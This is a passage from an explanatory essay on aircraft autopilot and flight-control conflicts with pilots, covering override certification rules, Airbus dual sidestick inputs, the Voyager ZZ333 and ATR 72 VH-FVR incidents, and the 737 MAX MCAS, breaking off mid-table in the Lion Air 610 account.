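Several manufacturers had moved towards force-based disconnects after problems in service. ATR added force sensors to the column after crews on approach forgot to disconnect the autopilot and fought its trim. On older 737s, a firm push or pull on the column switched the autopilot to a mode in which it followed the pilot's inputs. Boeing replaced this with a disconnect on new 737 NGs because crews did not always recognise the change of mode.

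The Fokker 70 and 100 once had the same three attributes as the Saab. In November 2000, ice jammed the controls of a Fokker 100 approaching Paris. As the pilots struggled with the controls, the autopilot engaged without either of them noticing, and it trimmed nose-up while they pushed the column forward. After the ice cleared, they still had to hold the column almost fully forward, and the commander had passengers moved to the front of the cabin to help bring the nose down. He finally turned the manual trim wheel, which disconnected the autopilot.

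By July 2006 the Dutch authorities knew of at least ten cases of Fokker crews overpowering an autopilot they had neglected to disconnect. They ordered a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot held the trim switches for more than 1.5 seconds. As of April 2015, Fokker had received no further reports of such incidents.

That is good evidence for the trim-switch remedy, but the remedy only works if pilots use the switches. Near Bournemouth in 2007, the autopilot of a Boeing 737 was already off but had left the aircraft badly out of trim. The crew first used the trim switches 50 seconds after pushing the column fully forward, by which time the aircraft had pitched up to 44 degrees and stalled. The AAIB therefore preferred a disconnect triggered by force, since a pilot who wants to regain control will already be pushing or pulling.

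### Sweden's dissent

The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK), representing the country where Saab designed the aircraft, disagreed with the AAIB's recommendations and had its comments appended to the report. SHK (2016) argued that the aircraft was properly certified and behaved as designed. It said that the lightning had not made the aircraft descend, and that the pilots had numerous warnings that the autopilot was on and no indication that it was off. SHK attributed the incident to the crew's insufficient understanding and handling of the systems. It therefore considered training the remedy and modifying a whole fleet disproportionate.

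Saab told the AAIB that the autopilot's main purpose was to assist a qualified crew, not to disconnect. It argued that letting the trim switches disconnect the autopilot would cause more accidental disconnects, and that a crew this disoriented might have fared worse without it. Saab could not document why the original designers had disabled the switches. Saab and the autopilot's manufacturer each attributed the decision to the other.

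SHK was right about the certification, but that is little evidence that the design was safe. When the authorities certified the Saab 2000 in 1994, neither the US nor the European rule specified how an autopilot should respond to an override. Saab's point about disorientation is stronger, because the pilots believed they were descending when they were climbing, and disconnecting the autopilot would not have corrected that belief. Still, the autopilot was not protecting them from their confusion, since its trim drove the aircraft into the dive and they regained control only after it disconnected.

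Loganair did what SHK favoured. It briefed its pilots within days and added the conflict to their simulator training. It also told them to press the disconnect button even after an automatic disconnect, and to confirm from the display that the autopilot was off. A pilot who followed this procedure after a lightning strike would switch off an autopilot that was still engaged, even if he or she believed it had already disconnected.

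### How the override rule developed

The rule, which did not apply to the Saab, resulted from the Nagoya accident. *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), a proposal from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), traced it to a study of cockpit automation that the FAA began after that accident and published in 1996.

The FAA's first step was a policy statement, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, which it proposed in August 1999 and completed in February 2001. Until then, it had treated autopilots mainly as conveniences and assumed that an attentive crew would notice if one behaved abnormally. It concluded that crews could not reliably detect this from the aircraft's motion and sounds. In the policy, the FAA asked manufacturers to provide both an audible and a visual caution before an out-of-trim condition became severe enough to require exceptional piloting skill.

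The policy did not call for a disconnect in every case. It stated that disconnecting "may not be the safest autopilot response", particularly when the aircraft was far enough out of trim for a disconnect to cause an upset. This is a real risk when the autopilot disconnects late, as the A310 at Moscow had shown, but less of a risk when it disconnects before the trim has moved far. The policy was also not binding, and FAA offices could set it aside where they thought it inappropriate.

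The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems*, which took effect on 11 May 2006, introduced a binding requirement. It added paragraph (l) to section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the US rule for autopilots on large aircraft. The paragraph, as it appears in the code's online edition (the eCFR), prohibits the autopilot from creating "a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the controls.

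The FAA chose "potential hazard" over an advisory committee's suggestion, "unsafe condition", because in US law the latter triggers mandatory repairs to aircraft already in service. "Potential hazard" also covers a state that becomes dangerous only if something else happens, such as the pilot letting go of the column. The FAA decided against prohibiting overrides, since a crew might need one as a last resort. Europe adopted a parallel rule in December 2007 that kept the phrase "unsafe condition", and EASA regarded the two as equivalent.

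Neither rule applied retrospectively to the Saab 2000. The FAA told the AAIB that the design would not pass, because the trim could make the pilot's inputs ineffective. EASA said it could not tell whether the design would pass without design data and flight and simulator tests.

The guidance on meeting the rule offered manufacturers two options. The first was an autopilot that disconnects when the pilot applies a "significant" force, meaning one that shows the pilot intends to overpower it. The 25-pound figure is an example from some aircraft types, not a universal limit, and the guidance accepts higher forces for approach, landing and go-around. With this option, the autopilot should not trim against a pilot who is applying less than the disconnect force if this would cause unacceptable aircraft motion when the autopilot disconnects.

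The second route allowed an autopilot to stay engaged under any force, provided that overriding it created no potential hazard. The manufacturer could deal with the hazard through "an appropriate alert and flightcrew procedure". This route did not include the warning about opposing trim, although trim has more time to build up if the autopilot never disconnects. The FAA later said it had left the warning out inadvertently.

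### Orders for existing aircraft

The AAIB made five recommendations in August 2016. In three of them, it asked regulators to review existing aircraft and modify them where necessary. The AAIB's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (2024), a record of the replies, shows that the regulators were reluctant to require force-based disconnects on old designs.

In February 2017 EASA said that simple improvements to the Saab 2000 might be worth evaluating, but that changing the autopilot to disconnect when a pilot applies force to the column would be disproportionate. The AAIB rated this response "Partially Adequate" and closed the recommendation. The AAIB's *What is a safety recommendation* explains that closing a recommendation made before 2019 does not necessarily mean that anyone has fixed the problem. EASA did then issue Airworthiness Directive 2018-0240 for the Saab 2000, which it later cited as its response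 to the recommendation.

The FAA replied in December 2016 that it knew of no other large airliner without at least one of three protections: a force disconnect, a trim-switch disconnect, or a cutout that acts when the trim opposes the pilot. But EASA's wider review also identified the BAe 146, a British regional jet that the AAIB had not included in its survey. In February 2022, more than seven years after the Sumburgh incident, the UK Civil Aviation Authority issued Airworthiness Directive G-2022-0002, which EASA adopted. It requires a modification so that the trim switch on either pilot's control wheel disconnects the autopilot, the same kind of remedy the Fokkers received.

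Opposing trim can also occur in aircraft other than old airliners. In its current guidance page *Overpowering Autopilot Servos*, Garmin warns that even a small force on the pitch controls can make an engaged autopilot trim the aircraft out of balance, possibly to the limit of its trim travel.

### The dispute over mandatory disconnect

The other two recommendations concerned future designs. The AAIB wanted the FAA and EASA to accept only autopilots that disconnect when the pilot applies significant force to the controls and that do not trim against the pilot. In practice, this would have removed the second route from the guidance.

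The FAA answered in September 2017 that modern fly-by-wire aircraft already worked this way, but that the approach might not be feasible for modifications to older aircraft or for new versions of them. It also argued that other designs, including trim-switch disconnects and trim cutouts, could prevent the hazard. It agreed that trim should not oppose an override in a way that produced unacceptable motion, and promised to extend that warning to autopilots that stay engaged.

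EASA made a similar change in 2020, in Amendment 26 to its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. Under the new guidance, the trim should not oppose the crew during a sustained override "in any manner that would result in unacceptable aeroplane motion". However, the guidance still allows mitigation through an alert and a procedure. EASA explained that some autopilots have no force sensors to trigger a disconnect. Their manufacturers would have to show that the alert attracts the crew's attention and comes early enough for them to recover safely.

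The AAIB rejected this. G-LGNO had an alert, and the manual had a checklist for the mistrim caution, but neither overcame the pilots' instinctive reactions. An aircraft with the same three attributes could still be approved under the new wording. The AAIB saw "no evidential basis or technological need" for allowing a less safe method, and rated EASA's response "Not Adequate".

The AAIB has the better case on alerts. EASA's test is reasonable in principle, but a manufacturer would have to show that the alert works on startled pilots who have misdiagnosed the problem. The experiment by Dehais and colleagues suggests that this would be hard. The FAA had also told the AAIB that the Saab's trim response would make compliance difficult regardless of its alerts.

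The evidence on disconnects favours the regulators' more flexible position. The 747, 757 and 767 prevent opposing trim without always disconnecting, and the AAIB's analysis found that stopping the trim would have left G-LGNO controllable. The Fokker modification also appears to have worked without force sensors. In all these incidents, the trim kept running against the pilot, so a ban on opposing trim has stronger support than a requirement for one particular kind of disconnect. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, likewise asks for crews to be able to override automatic trim manually and to receive clear alerts.

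### Change 2

The FAA's promised revision, Change 2 to Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, took years to appear. A US Department of Transportation review had put it on hold by August 2020, and the public comment period did not end until October 2023. In February 2022 the FAA described the draft as saying, in almost the same words as EASA's guidance, that trim should not oppose the crew in any manner that would result in unacceptable motion. The AAIB replied that the text should rule out trim that opposes the crew, regardless of any alert or procedure.

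On 11 June 2024 the FAA said it had adopted the AAIB's recommendation in the final version, which it expected to publish by 30 September. It has since issued the change. The catalogue entry for the circular, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), lists it as active but gives only the original date, 27 October 2014. The entry does not show exactly when the FAA issued Change 2 or whether it keeps the alert-and-procedure option.

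The FAA's statements on that option differ. Its 2022 description added a limit on trim but did not exclude alerts as mitigation, while in its 2024 letter the FAA implied that it had accepted the stricter position. The AAIB was waiting for the final text to settle the question, and in July 2024 it still listed the recommendation as open. Its parallel recommendation to EASA was also open, and Change 2 could not resolve it because the change does not amend the European guidance.

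## Two pilots on separate sidesticks or linked columns

The rules on overriding an autopilot do not cover a conflict between the two pilots. Airlines try to prevent such conflicts with a procedure in which one pilot flies, the other monitors, and a pilot who wants to take over announces "I have control". Sometimes both pilots still move their controls at once, which pilots call a dual input.

The result depends partly on whether the two sets of controls are linked. In most airliners with control columns, moving one column also moves the other. In Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, each pilot has a sidestick, a short stick beside the seat, which moves independently of the other pilot's.

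### How Airbus combines two sidesticks

Jetstar's manual for the A320 and A321 describes the Airbus rule. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau quotes it in the ATSB's *Control issues during landing and go-around involving Airbus A321, VH-OYF, Sydney Airport* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Each stick sends its own electrical signals to the flight control computers.
2. If both pilots move their sticks, the computers add the signals algebraically, so opposite inputs subtract from each other.
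3. The computers limit the total to the equivalent of one stick at full travel.
4. Two green lights come on in front of the pilots, and a recorded voice announces "dual input".
5. Either pilot can cancel the other stick by pressing and holding a button on his or her own. The voice then announces "priority left" or "priority right".

If both pilots use the button, the last one to press and hold it gets control, according to AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer*. After 30 seconds the priority latches, and the other stick stays off even when the pilot releases the button. This helps if a colleague has collapsed over the controls, but it does not settle a dispute. FlyByWire Simulations' *Lateral Console*, a guide to a simulated A380 cockpit, explains that a brief press of the button on the cancelled stick reactivates it.

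Let a and b be the positions of the two sticks as fractions of full travel, with back (nose-up) positive. The combined command is C = a + b, limited to the range from −1 to +1.

| Case | Captain (a) | First officer (b) | Sum | Command (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite full inputs | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal opposite inputs | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Same direction | +0.7 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.0 |

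In the first case, the pilots' inputs cancel out and neither gets the response they commanded. The resulting command of zero does not level the aircraft, because in normal operation the Airbus control law treats a centred stick as an instruction to hold the present flight path. If the aircraft is in a dive, it will stay in the dive.

In the second case the captain gets a weaker response than he asked for, and he can correct that by pulling further without learning the cause. Something similar happened at Sydney in August 1991, when the captain of an Ansett Australia A320 abandoned a landing because a DC-10 on a crossing runway might not stop in time. *A320 Attitude Control Input and DC-10 Autobrake System Anomalies* (Ladkin, 1996) reproduces parts of the official report. For about 12 seconds the captain pulled back while the first officer's stick alternated between neutral and nose-down.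 The first officer had relaxed his grip but kept his hand on the stick, and was unaware of making any inputs. The captain got the pitch attitude he wanted, so he saw no need for the priority button, which the airline's procedures reserved for an abnormal response from the stick. The investigators thought the pilots would almost certainly have noticed the conflict at once if they could have felt each other's movements.

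In the third case both pilots want the nose up, and it rises more than either intended. The ATSB's *In-flight upset, inadvertent pitch disconnect, and continued operation with serious damage* (2019) summarises a 2006 Airbus article on how dual inputs arise. Some are accidental knocks. Others are "comfort" inputs, small corrections by a monitoring pilot who wants to improve the flight path. The largest and longest are "instinctive" reactions to sudden danger, usually in the same direction as the flying pilot's input. Comfort inputs can also cause trouble. In 2005 the captain of an A340 landing at Melbourne tried to help his co-pilot with comfort inputs, without the co-pilot knowing. The aircraft touched down with 15 degrees of yaw, and part of a tyre came away from its wheel.

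The alert and the button can work well. On 26 June 2025, the captain of a Jetstar A321 landing at Sydney ordered a go-around just before touchdown. The first officer began it, and the captain instinctively moved his own stick. Their inputs overlapped for six seconds. The captain told the ATSB that he had not known he was touching the stick until he heard "dual input". He then pressed the button, announced that he had control and continued the go-around. The handover interrupted the crew's actions, and they retracted the first stage of flap late, but this caused no harm.

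The same rule applied on Air France flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, after its crew had lost track of the situation. French investigators found that the pilot in the left seat took priority about three minutes before the crash, and that the pilot in the right seat took it back almost immediately without saying so. The button let control switch twice within seconds without the pilots agreeing who was flying. In about the last 45 seconds, both pilots were moving their sticks at once, according to the flight recorder. These dual inputs did not cause the accident, since the aircraft had by then been stalled for more than two minutes.

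### Voyager ZZ333: a camera against the captain's sidestick

On 9 February 2014, Royal Air Force Voyager ZZ333 was carrying 189 passengers and nine crew from Brize Norton in England to Camp Bastion in Afghanistan. The Voyager is a tanker and transport version of the Airbus A330 and has the same sidesticks. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 33,000 feet over the Black Sea, with the captain alone on the flight deck and the co-pilot in the forward galley.

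The captain had left a digital camera between his left armrest and the base of his stick. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Interim Report from the Service Inquiry Investigating the Incident Involving Voyager ZZ333* (2014), his seat moved one minute and 44 seconds before the dive, and at the same moment the stick began to give a small, steady nose-down command. The seat then moved again, and the armrest pushed the camera against the stick and held the stick fully forward.

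The aircraft lost 4,440 feet in 27 seconds, descending at up to about 15,000 feet per minute. The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in towards the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick and pressed the autopilot disconnect button, but neither had any effect. The co-pilot, weightless, made his way back through the open flight deck door. The final inquiry, quoted by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal (2015), described him with his feet on the flight deck roof, reaching down to pull his own stick. Both pilots remembered hearing the dual input warning.

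Fly-by-wire Airbus types have the force-based disconnect that the Sumburgh investigators preferred, but the force sensor responds the same way whether a hand or a camera pushes the stick. The Voyager inquiry also found 26 accidental autopilot disconnects on the fleet between April 2012 and March 2014, and crews had not entered any of them in a flight safety reporting system. Saab therefore had some basis for objecting that making the autopilot easier to disconnect would cause more accidental disconnects, though an unwanted disconnect is usually much easier to handle than a jammed stick.

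Because the aircraft added the two stick inputs together, the co-pilot could not raise the nose by pulling back. The camera was holding the captain's stick at −1. If the co-pilot pulled halfway back, the total was −0.5, still nose-down. If he pulled all the way back, the total was zero, and the aircraft would have tended to hold its current flight path.

The co-pilot could have taken full control by holding the priority button on his own stick, which would have removed the captain's stick from the sum. The dual input warning indicates that neither pilot had priority for at least part of the dive. The captain's attempt to disconnect the autopilot carried a further risk, because the same button on an Airbus sidestick both disconnects the autopilot and takes priority. If the captain had kept holding it while the co-pilot pulled, he would have given priority to the jammed stick and cancelled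 the only stick that still moved freely. Airbus provided the button mainly for cases such as an incapacitated pilot, when a colleague in the other seat can press it, but the other seat was empty for the first part of this dive.

The flight envelope protection ended the dive. Airbus's normal control law limits nose-down pitch to about 15 degrees, however far forward a pilot pushes. ZZ333 slightly overshot this, reaching 17 degrees within ten seconds, but without the limit the fully forward stick would have pitched it down further. Three seconds later the high-speed protection came on, reducing the effect of the forward stick and adding a nose-up command. The aircraft began to pull out while the camera was still holding the captain's stick forward. Its speed peaked at 358 knots, just under the certified limit of 365.

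The inquiry concluded that neither pilot had control for 33 seconds, until someone dislodged the camera, and that the pilots' inputs did not cause the initial recovery. SKYbrary's summary, *A332 MRTT, en-route, south eastern Black Sea, 2014*, also credits the recovery entirely to the protection system. The crew then reduced thrust, raised the nose and levelled off at 31,000 feet.

The captain nearly removed this safeguard because he suspected an autopilot fault. He considered switching off the units that supply air data and attitude to the flight control computers, which would have put the aircraft into direct law, where the sticks command the control surfaces without envelope protection. The inquiry judged that, with the camera still in place, the aircraft would then have exceeded 365 knots by a significant margin and might have suffered serious damage. Disconnecting the automation makes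 sense when the automation is wrong, as it was for the crews at Nagoya and Sumburgh, but on ZZ333 the automation was the only controller giving a useful command.

The protection responded to the aircraft's attitude and speed, not to the jam that caused them. Unlike the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, it also took no account of the ground. ZZ333 had 33,000 feet in which to recover, but 25 passengers and seven crew were still left temporarily unfit for duty.

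In more than 190 million flight hours, Airbus had received no earlier report of an object lodging between an armrest and a sidestick in this way. Investigators reproduced the event in simulations and found that objects could lodge in the gap and generate the same command.

### The ATR 72 near Sydney

With linked controls, the co-pilot of the Voyager ZZ333 would have found his own stick held forward and might have recognised the jam sooner. Pilots and investigators have often proposed such a link as a remedy for dual inputs, but it does not always prevent them. Eleven days after the Voyager incident, two pilots with linked columns damaged the tail of an airliner because neither knew that the other was on the controls.

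On 20 February 2014, an ATR 72 turboprop, VH-FVR, operated by Virgin Australia Regional Airlines, was descending towards Sydney with 52 people on board. A sudden loss of tailwind raised the airspeed towards the 250-knot limit. The first officer, who was flying, reduced power and pulled the nose up. The captain doubted this would be enough and, without announcing it, took hold of his column and pulled as well.

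The captain's pull reached 45 decanewtons, or about 46 kg. The manufacturer, ATR, analysed a sample of about 30,000 flights for the ATSB and found that the largest force between take-off and landing was about 31 kg. Because the columns were linked, the two pilots' pulls added together. The nose rose from 4.5 degrees below the horizon to 9 degrees above it in about a second, and the load reached 3.3 g, beyond the aircraft's limit.

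The first officer had begun to ease off, as he had after two earlier pulls, and then pushed forward. The pilots were now applying opposing forces, and the difference triggered a mechanism that separated the two columns. On an ATR, each column then moves only the elevator on its own side of the tail. The two elevators moved in opposite directions, and at that speed the uneven load exceeded the strength of the horizontal stabilizer. A cabin crew member broke her leg. Engineers missed the damage at the inspection that followed, and the aircraft flew 13 more times before a suspected bird strike led someone to look closely at the tail.

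ATR provided the uncoupling mechanism so that if ice or a loose object jams one side, the pilots can break the link and fly with the other. But the mechanism measures only force, so it cannot distinguish a jam from two pilots making opposing inputs. The A300's torque limiter at Nagoya similarly could not distinguish a faulty autopilot from a healthy one.

Testing had not covered this case. The ATSB found that ATR had not accounted for the brief, large elevator movements that follow when a flexible control system disconnects under tension. ATR later modelled a disconnect caused by a jam and found that the load at maximum speed could slightly exceed the certification figure, but that the structure had enough reserve strength. It did not report a similar analysis for one pilot pulling while the other pushes.

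The link also did not make the conflict clear to the pilots. The cables between the columns stretch, so a column can move forward when its pilot pushes, even while the other pilot is pulling. In a safety issue addressed to ATR, the ATSB (2019) argued that this limited the pilots' ability to feel each other's inputs, and noted that the aircraft had no warning light or voice alert for the conflict.

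ATR disagreed, saying that the monitoring pilot can see the column move with the flying pilot's inputs, and that anyone who joins in will notice a heavier or lighter force than expected. In response to a related ATSB finding, it also argued that large airliners are designed on the assumption that one pilot flies and that standard procedures rule out dual inputs. It pointed out that the 3.3 g load came from two pilots pulling in the same direction before the columns separated, so a rigid link would have allowed it too.

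ATR is right about the 3.3 g. Any mechanical link adds the two pilots' pulls together, and a stiffer one would not have stopped the captain from pulling too. Unlike the ATR, an Airbus limits the combined stick command to what one pilot could command alone, and its normal control law also limits the load on the aircraft.

The argument about procedures is much weaker, because ATR's own data contradict it. The company found 30 dual inputs in 53,271 flights, or about one per 1,800 flights. Twenty-five were in opposite directions, and most happened on final approach. Certification guidance describes a failure as "probable" if it occurs more than roughly once in 100,000 flight hours, and these dual inputs were some 60 times more frequent. Most had minor consequences, and VH-FVR was the only case above 200 knots, but the ATSB still had good reason to reject the claim that procedures were sufficient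 protection.

ATR's remark about unusual force is true but does not answer the objection, because pilots can tell from a force on the controls that something is wrong, but not what is causing it. The pilots of VH-FVR said the aircraft felt heavy and did not respond as they expected. The Sumburgh crew had also misread a heavy column.

In November 2024 the ATSB closed both of its recommendations to ATR as "not addressed". A further recommendation to EASA (ATSB, 2019) is still open. European design standards require control systems strong enough to withstand both pilots' inputs at once, but do not require manufacturers to consider how those inputs affect control of the aircraft. EASA replied that better training in preventing and recovering from upsets should come before any change to the standard.

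### The Air France 777 and the dual inputs nobody reported

The same conflict can occur in a more rigid, computerized system. On 5 April 2022, an Air France Boeing 777 from New York was approaching Paris in cloud, with the co-pilot flying by hand. According to BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France*, a bank angle of 6 degrees surprised the co-pilot, and he began a go-around. The captain, surprised by how fast the nose came up, pushed forward against him. Both pilots then made inputs for 53 seconds.

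The 777 is fly-by-wire, but its columns are linked. If the opposing forces in pitch differ by more than 23 kg, the link separates, as it did here for 12 seconds. BEA's *Dual inputs* explains that the computers then use the average of the two column positions, and that the columns rejoin automatically once the forces drop.

Averaging gives C = (a + b)/2, which weights both inputs equally, whichever pilot is right. One column fully back and the other fully forward give zero, as they would on an Airbus. But for a pull of 0.8 against a push of 0.3, the average is 0.25, half the Airbus result. A pilot pulling fully back against a column jammed in the centre would get half the command he intended. Averaging avoids the doubled commands that can result from summing, but it weakens the response when one pilot is trying to overcome an opposing input.

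The crew regained control of the flight path and landed from a second approach. FlightGlobal reported that the BEA found no fault in the flight controls.

A day earlier, an Air Tahiti ATR 72 hit windshear on approach to Hiva Oa in French Polynesia. The captain feared a hard landing and began making control inputs alongside the other pilot. Both pilots made inputs for about ten seconds, continuing even after the captain announced that he was taking over. The control columns separated, and ATR pilots cannot reconnect them in flight. The crew discussed the situation and made another approach, to the opposite end of the runway.

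These cases led the BEA to examine how often dual inputs occur on aircraft with linked columns. It observed that people in the industry had long regarded them as a problem specific to independent sidesticks. Air France searched five years of flight data from its Boeing 777s and 787s and found no other case in which the controls had separated. It did find ordinary dual inputs, mostly brief actions by the monitoring pilot as the aircraft lifted off or was about to touch down. On the 777s in 2022, the rate was 0.4 per 1,000 flights, compared with 0.44 on the airline's Airbus fleet.

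The rate in ATR's sample was 0.56 per 1,000. The three figures are not strictly comparable, since the companies used different detection methods, but they give no sign that linked columns prevent dual inputs. Reporting did differ, because an Airbus crew hears "dual input" and often files a report, while a 777 crew hears nothing and may not know that anything happened. The problem was probably thought to be peculiar to sidesticks in large part because sidestick aircraft had an alarm for it.

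A link may still be useful despite these data. Most of the dual inputs that Air France found were brief, and a link may help keep them brief. It may also let a monitoring pilot notice a bad input before any conflict begins, which the rates do not measure. That possibility matters for a case like Air France 447, where one pilot's sustained nose-up inputs were hard for the other to see.

### Active sidesticks

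An active sidestick contains motors that can move it and change its resistance. An electronic link between two of these sticks can let each pilot feel the other's input without connecting rods or cables. Military aircraft with active sidesticks include the F-35 fighter, the CH-53K heavy-lift helicopter and the Embraer C-390 transport. The F-35 has only one seat, so its stick gives the pilot feedback only from the aircraft. The other two aircraft have two pilots, so the motors can also link their controls.

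The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested four pilots in a simulator scenario based on data from a 2009 accident. *Limited evaluation of the influence* suggests that coupled sticks can improve the monitoring pilot's awareness of what is going on. Niedermeier (2015), in *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare*, examined the same question during final approach and landing. Both studies focused on awareness, not on whether coupling reduces accidents, and pilots in a simulator study may pay more attention to the stick than a tired crew at the end of a night flight.

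Airbus seems to have tested coupled sidesticks and decided against them. The evidence is an article of unknown date that reads as an Airbus document, which the forum user A33Zab (2013) reposted in *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?*. It may not be authentic, and Airbus would have had an interest in defending its existing design, but the technical detail is specific. According to the article, coupled sticks made a trainee's inputs easier to follow, but sidesticks move so little that rapid inputs were hard to read under stress, and a small correction by the monitoring pilot would usually go unnoticed. The motors also added new failures, including a stick that could run away and injure a pilot's hand.

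According to the same article, Airbus then tried warnings instead, on A330 and A340 test flights in which its own pilots made unannounced dual inputs against visiting pilots. The visitors sometimes missed the lights, especially in daylight, and thought a vibrating stick was probably the only useful cue under high stress. The voice message had the lowest priority of all the spoken warnings, so it might come late in an emergency with several alarms. Yet the Jetstar manual describes only lights and a voice message, not a vibrating stick.

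If ZZ333 had had active sticks that copied each other faithfully, the jammed camera would have driven both of them forward. The co-pilot would have felt the problem immediately, but he would have had to overpower his own stick to correct it. Coupled sticks therefore need a way to separate, and the designer has to choose what triggers the separation.

Sampaio, Jones and Walko (2018) used a helicopter simulator with active controls to compare two triggers, a priority button and a force threshold that separates the controls automatically. Pilots took over successfully in the tests. A pilot has to recognise the conflict and remember the button to use it, which the pilots of ZZ333 had little chance to do. A force threshold does not depend on that recognition, but it can separate the controls of two pilots who do not know they are opposing each other's inputs, as it did on VH-FVR.

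## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim that repeatedly overrode the pilots

In two crashes less than five months apart, automatic trim pushed a Boeing 737 MAX's nose down while its pilots pulled back on their control columns. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

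The trim commands came from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that Boeing added to the MAX. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), gives the fullest account of how MCAS worked.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing's tests and analysis showed that the new engines were likely to make the control column too light at high angles of attack. US certification rules require the force needed to pull the column to increase as a manoeuvre tightens, and not to decrease as the aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS trimmed the nose down so that the pilot had to pull harder. It also kept the handling similar enough to that of the older 737s that their pilots could switch to the MAX without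 simulator training.

The original version worked as follows:

1. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.
2. One of the two flight control computers ran it on each flight, using the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side of the nose. The left computer took this role after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.
3. If the sensor's reading exceeded a threshold, the computer moved the stabilizer nose-down at about 0.27 degrees per second. The amount depended on the angle of attack and the speed, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 at high speed.
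4. When the reading fell again, the computer returned the stabilizer to its original position.
5. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could act again if the reading was still high.

The last step assumed that pilots would trim until the column force was gone, so each new activation would start with the aircraft in trim. If they only partly corrected the trim, the next activation started from the stabilizer's current position. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Since the stabilizer can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, two uncorrected activations could move it to its stop.

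According to the KNKT, MCAS would not have activated again if a crew had stopped using the trim switches, because using them reset the system. A pilot who trimmed a little each time was therefore worse off than one who did not trim at all, even though pilots learn to trim away a heavy force.

### Why pulling the column did not stop it

On earlier 737s, column cutout stopped nose-down electric trim when a pilot pulled back on the control column. In its 1994 letter about the Nagoya crash, the NTSB cited such cutouts as a protection that Airbus's competitors offered.

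Boeing kept the cutout on the MAX but made an exception for MCAS. Each control column has a module of switches that interrupt trim opposing the pilot's input. Boeing modified the first officer's module so that pulling back did not interrupt the trim while MCAS was active. When MCAS stopped, the cutout worked normally again.

Boeing made the exception because a pilot at a high angle of attack is usually pulling back on the control column, so the ordinary cutout would have blocked MCAS in the manoeuvres it was meant for. But the exception also applied when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS in level flight, and a pilot pulling back to stay level then had no automatic protection against the trim.

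The crew could cut power to the trim motor with two switches on the central pedestal. Unlike column cutout, these switches worked only if someone recognised a trim problem and decided to use them. The override rule introduced after Nagoya did not cover the conflict, because it applied to engaged autopilots and MCAS worked only with the autopilot off.

### A faulty sensor and a flight that survived

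The Lion Air aircraft had shown faulty speed and altitude indications for several days. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. A Florida repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the replacement in 2017. An installation test should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the test values, and the photographs he later offered as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

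On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, came on at take-off and did not stop. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began trimming nose-down. The crew took about 3 minutes 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to decide to use the cutout switches. They later restored the electric trim, but the problem returned and they cut it out again. They flew the rest of the way with the manual trim wheel, helped by an off-duty crew member travelling in the cockpit.

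In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreements between the speed and altitude displays but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The engineers in Jakarta and the crew who flew the aircraft the next morning therefore had no record of the most important symptoms.

An "AOA DISAGREE" alert could have pointed the engineers to the sensor. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard on the MAX, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

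### Lion Air 610: a captain who held the trim and a first officer who lost it

The stick shaker came on again as flight 610 left the runway. The captain's displays showed a different speed and altitude from the first officer's, and the pilots told air traffic control they had a flight control problem.

When the flaps came fully up about two minutes after take-off, MCAS ran for ten seconds and moved the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8. (One unit is one degree of stabilizer, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.) The captain asked for the flaps again, and extending them disabled MCAS for more than two and a half minutes. The crew then retracted them without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. Nothing in the cockpit or the manuals connected the flaps with the trim.

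MCAS activated at least 21 times over the next five minutes while the captain was flying. He countered nearly every activation with several seconds of nose-up trim and usually kept the stabilizer above 5 units. In one cycle, MCAS lowered the trim from 6.19 units to 4.67 in six seconds, and the captain brought it back to 6.27 in eight seconds. The aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet but never held a steady altitude.

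The first officer spent most of this time looking for and reading the unreliable airspeed checklist. Air traffic control also gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported the problem. At 23:30:48 UTC, the captain asked the first officer to take over without telling him that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim. The captain may not have realised how much he had been using.

The first officer pulled hard but trimmed only briefly. The flight recorder shows the result:

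| Cycle | Trim at start (units) | After MCAS | After first officer's trim | Net change | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −1.9 | not given |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | −0.1 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −2.1 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | not given | −1.0 | 93 lb (42 kg) |

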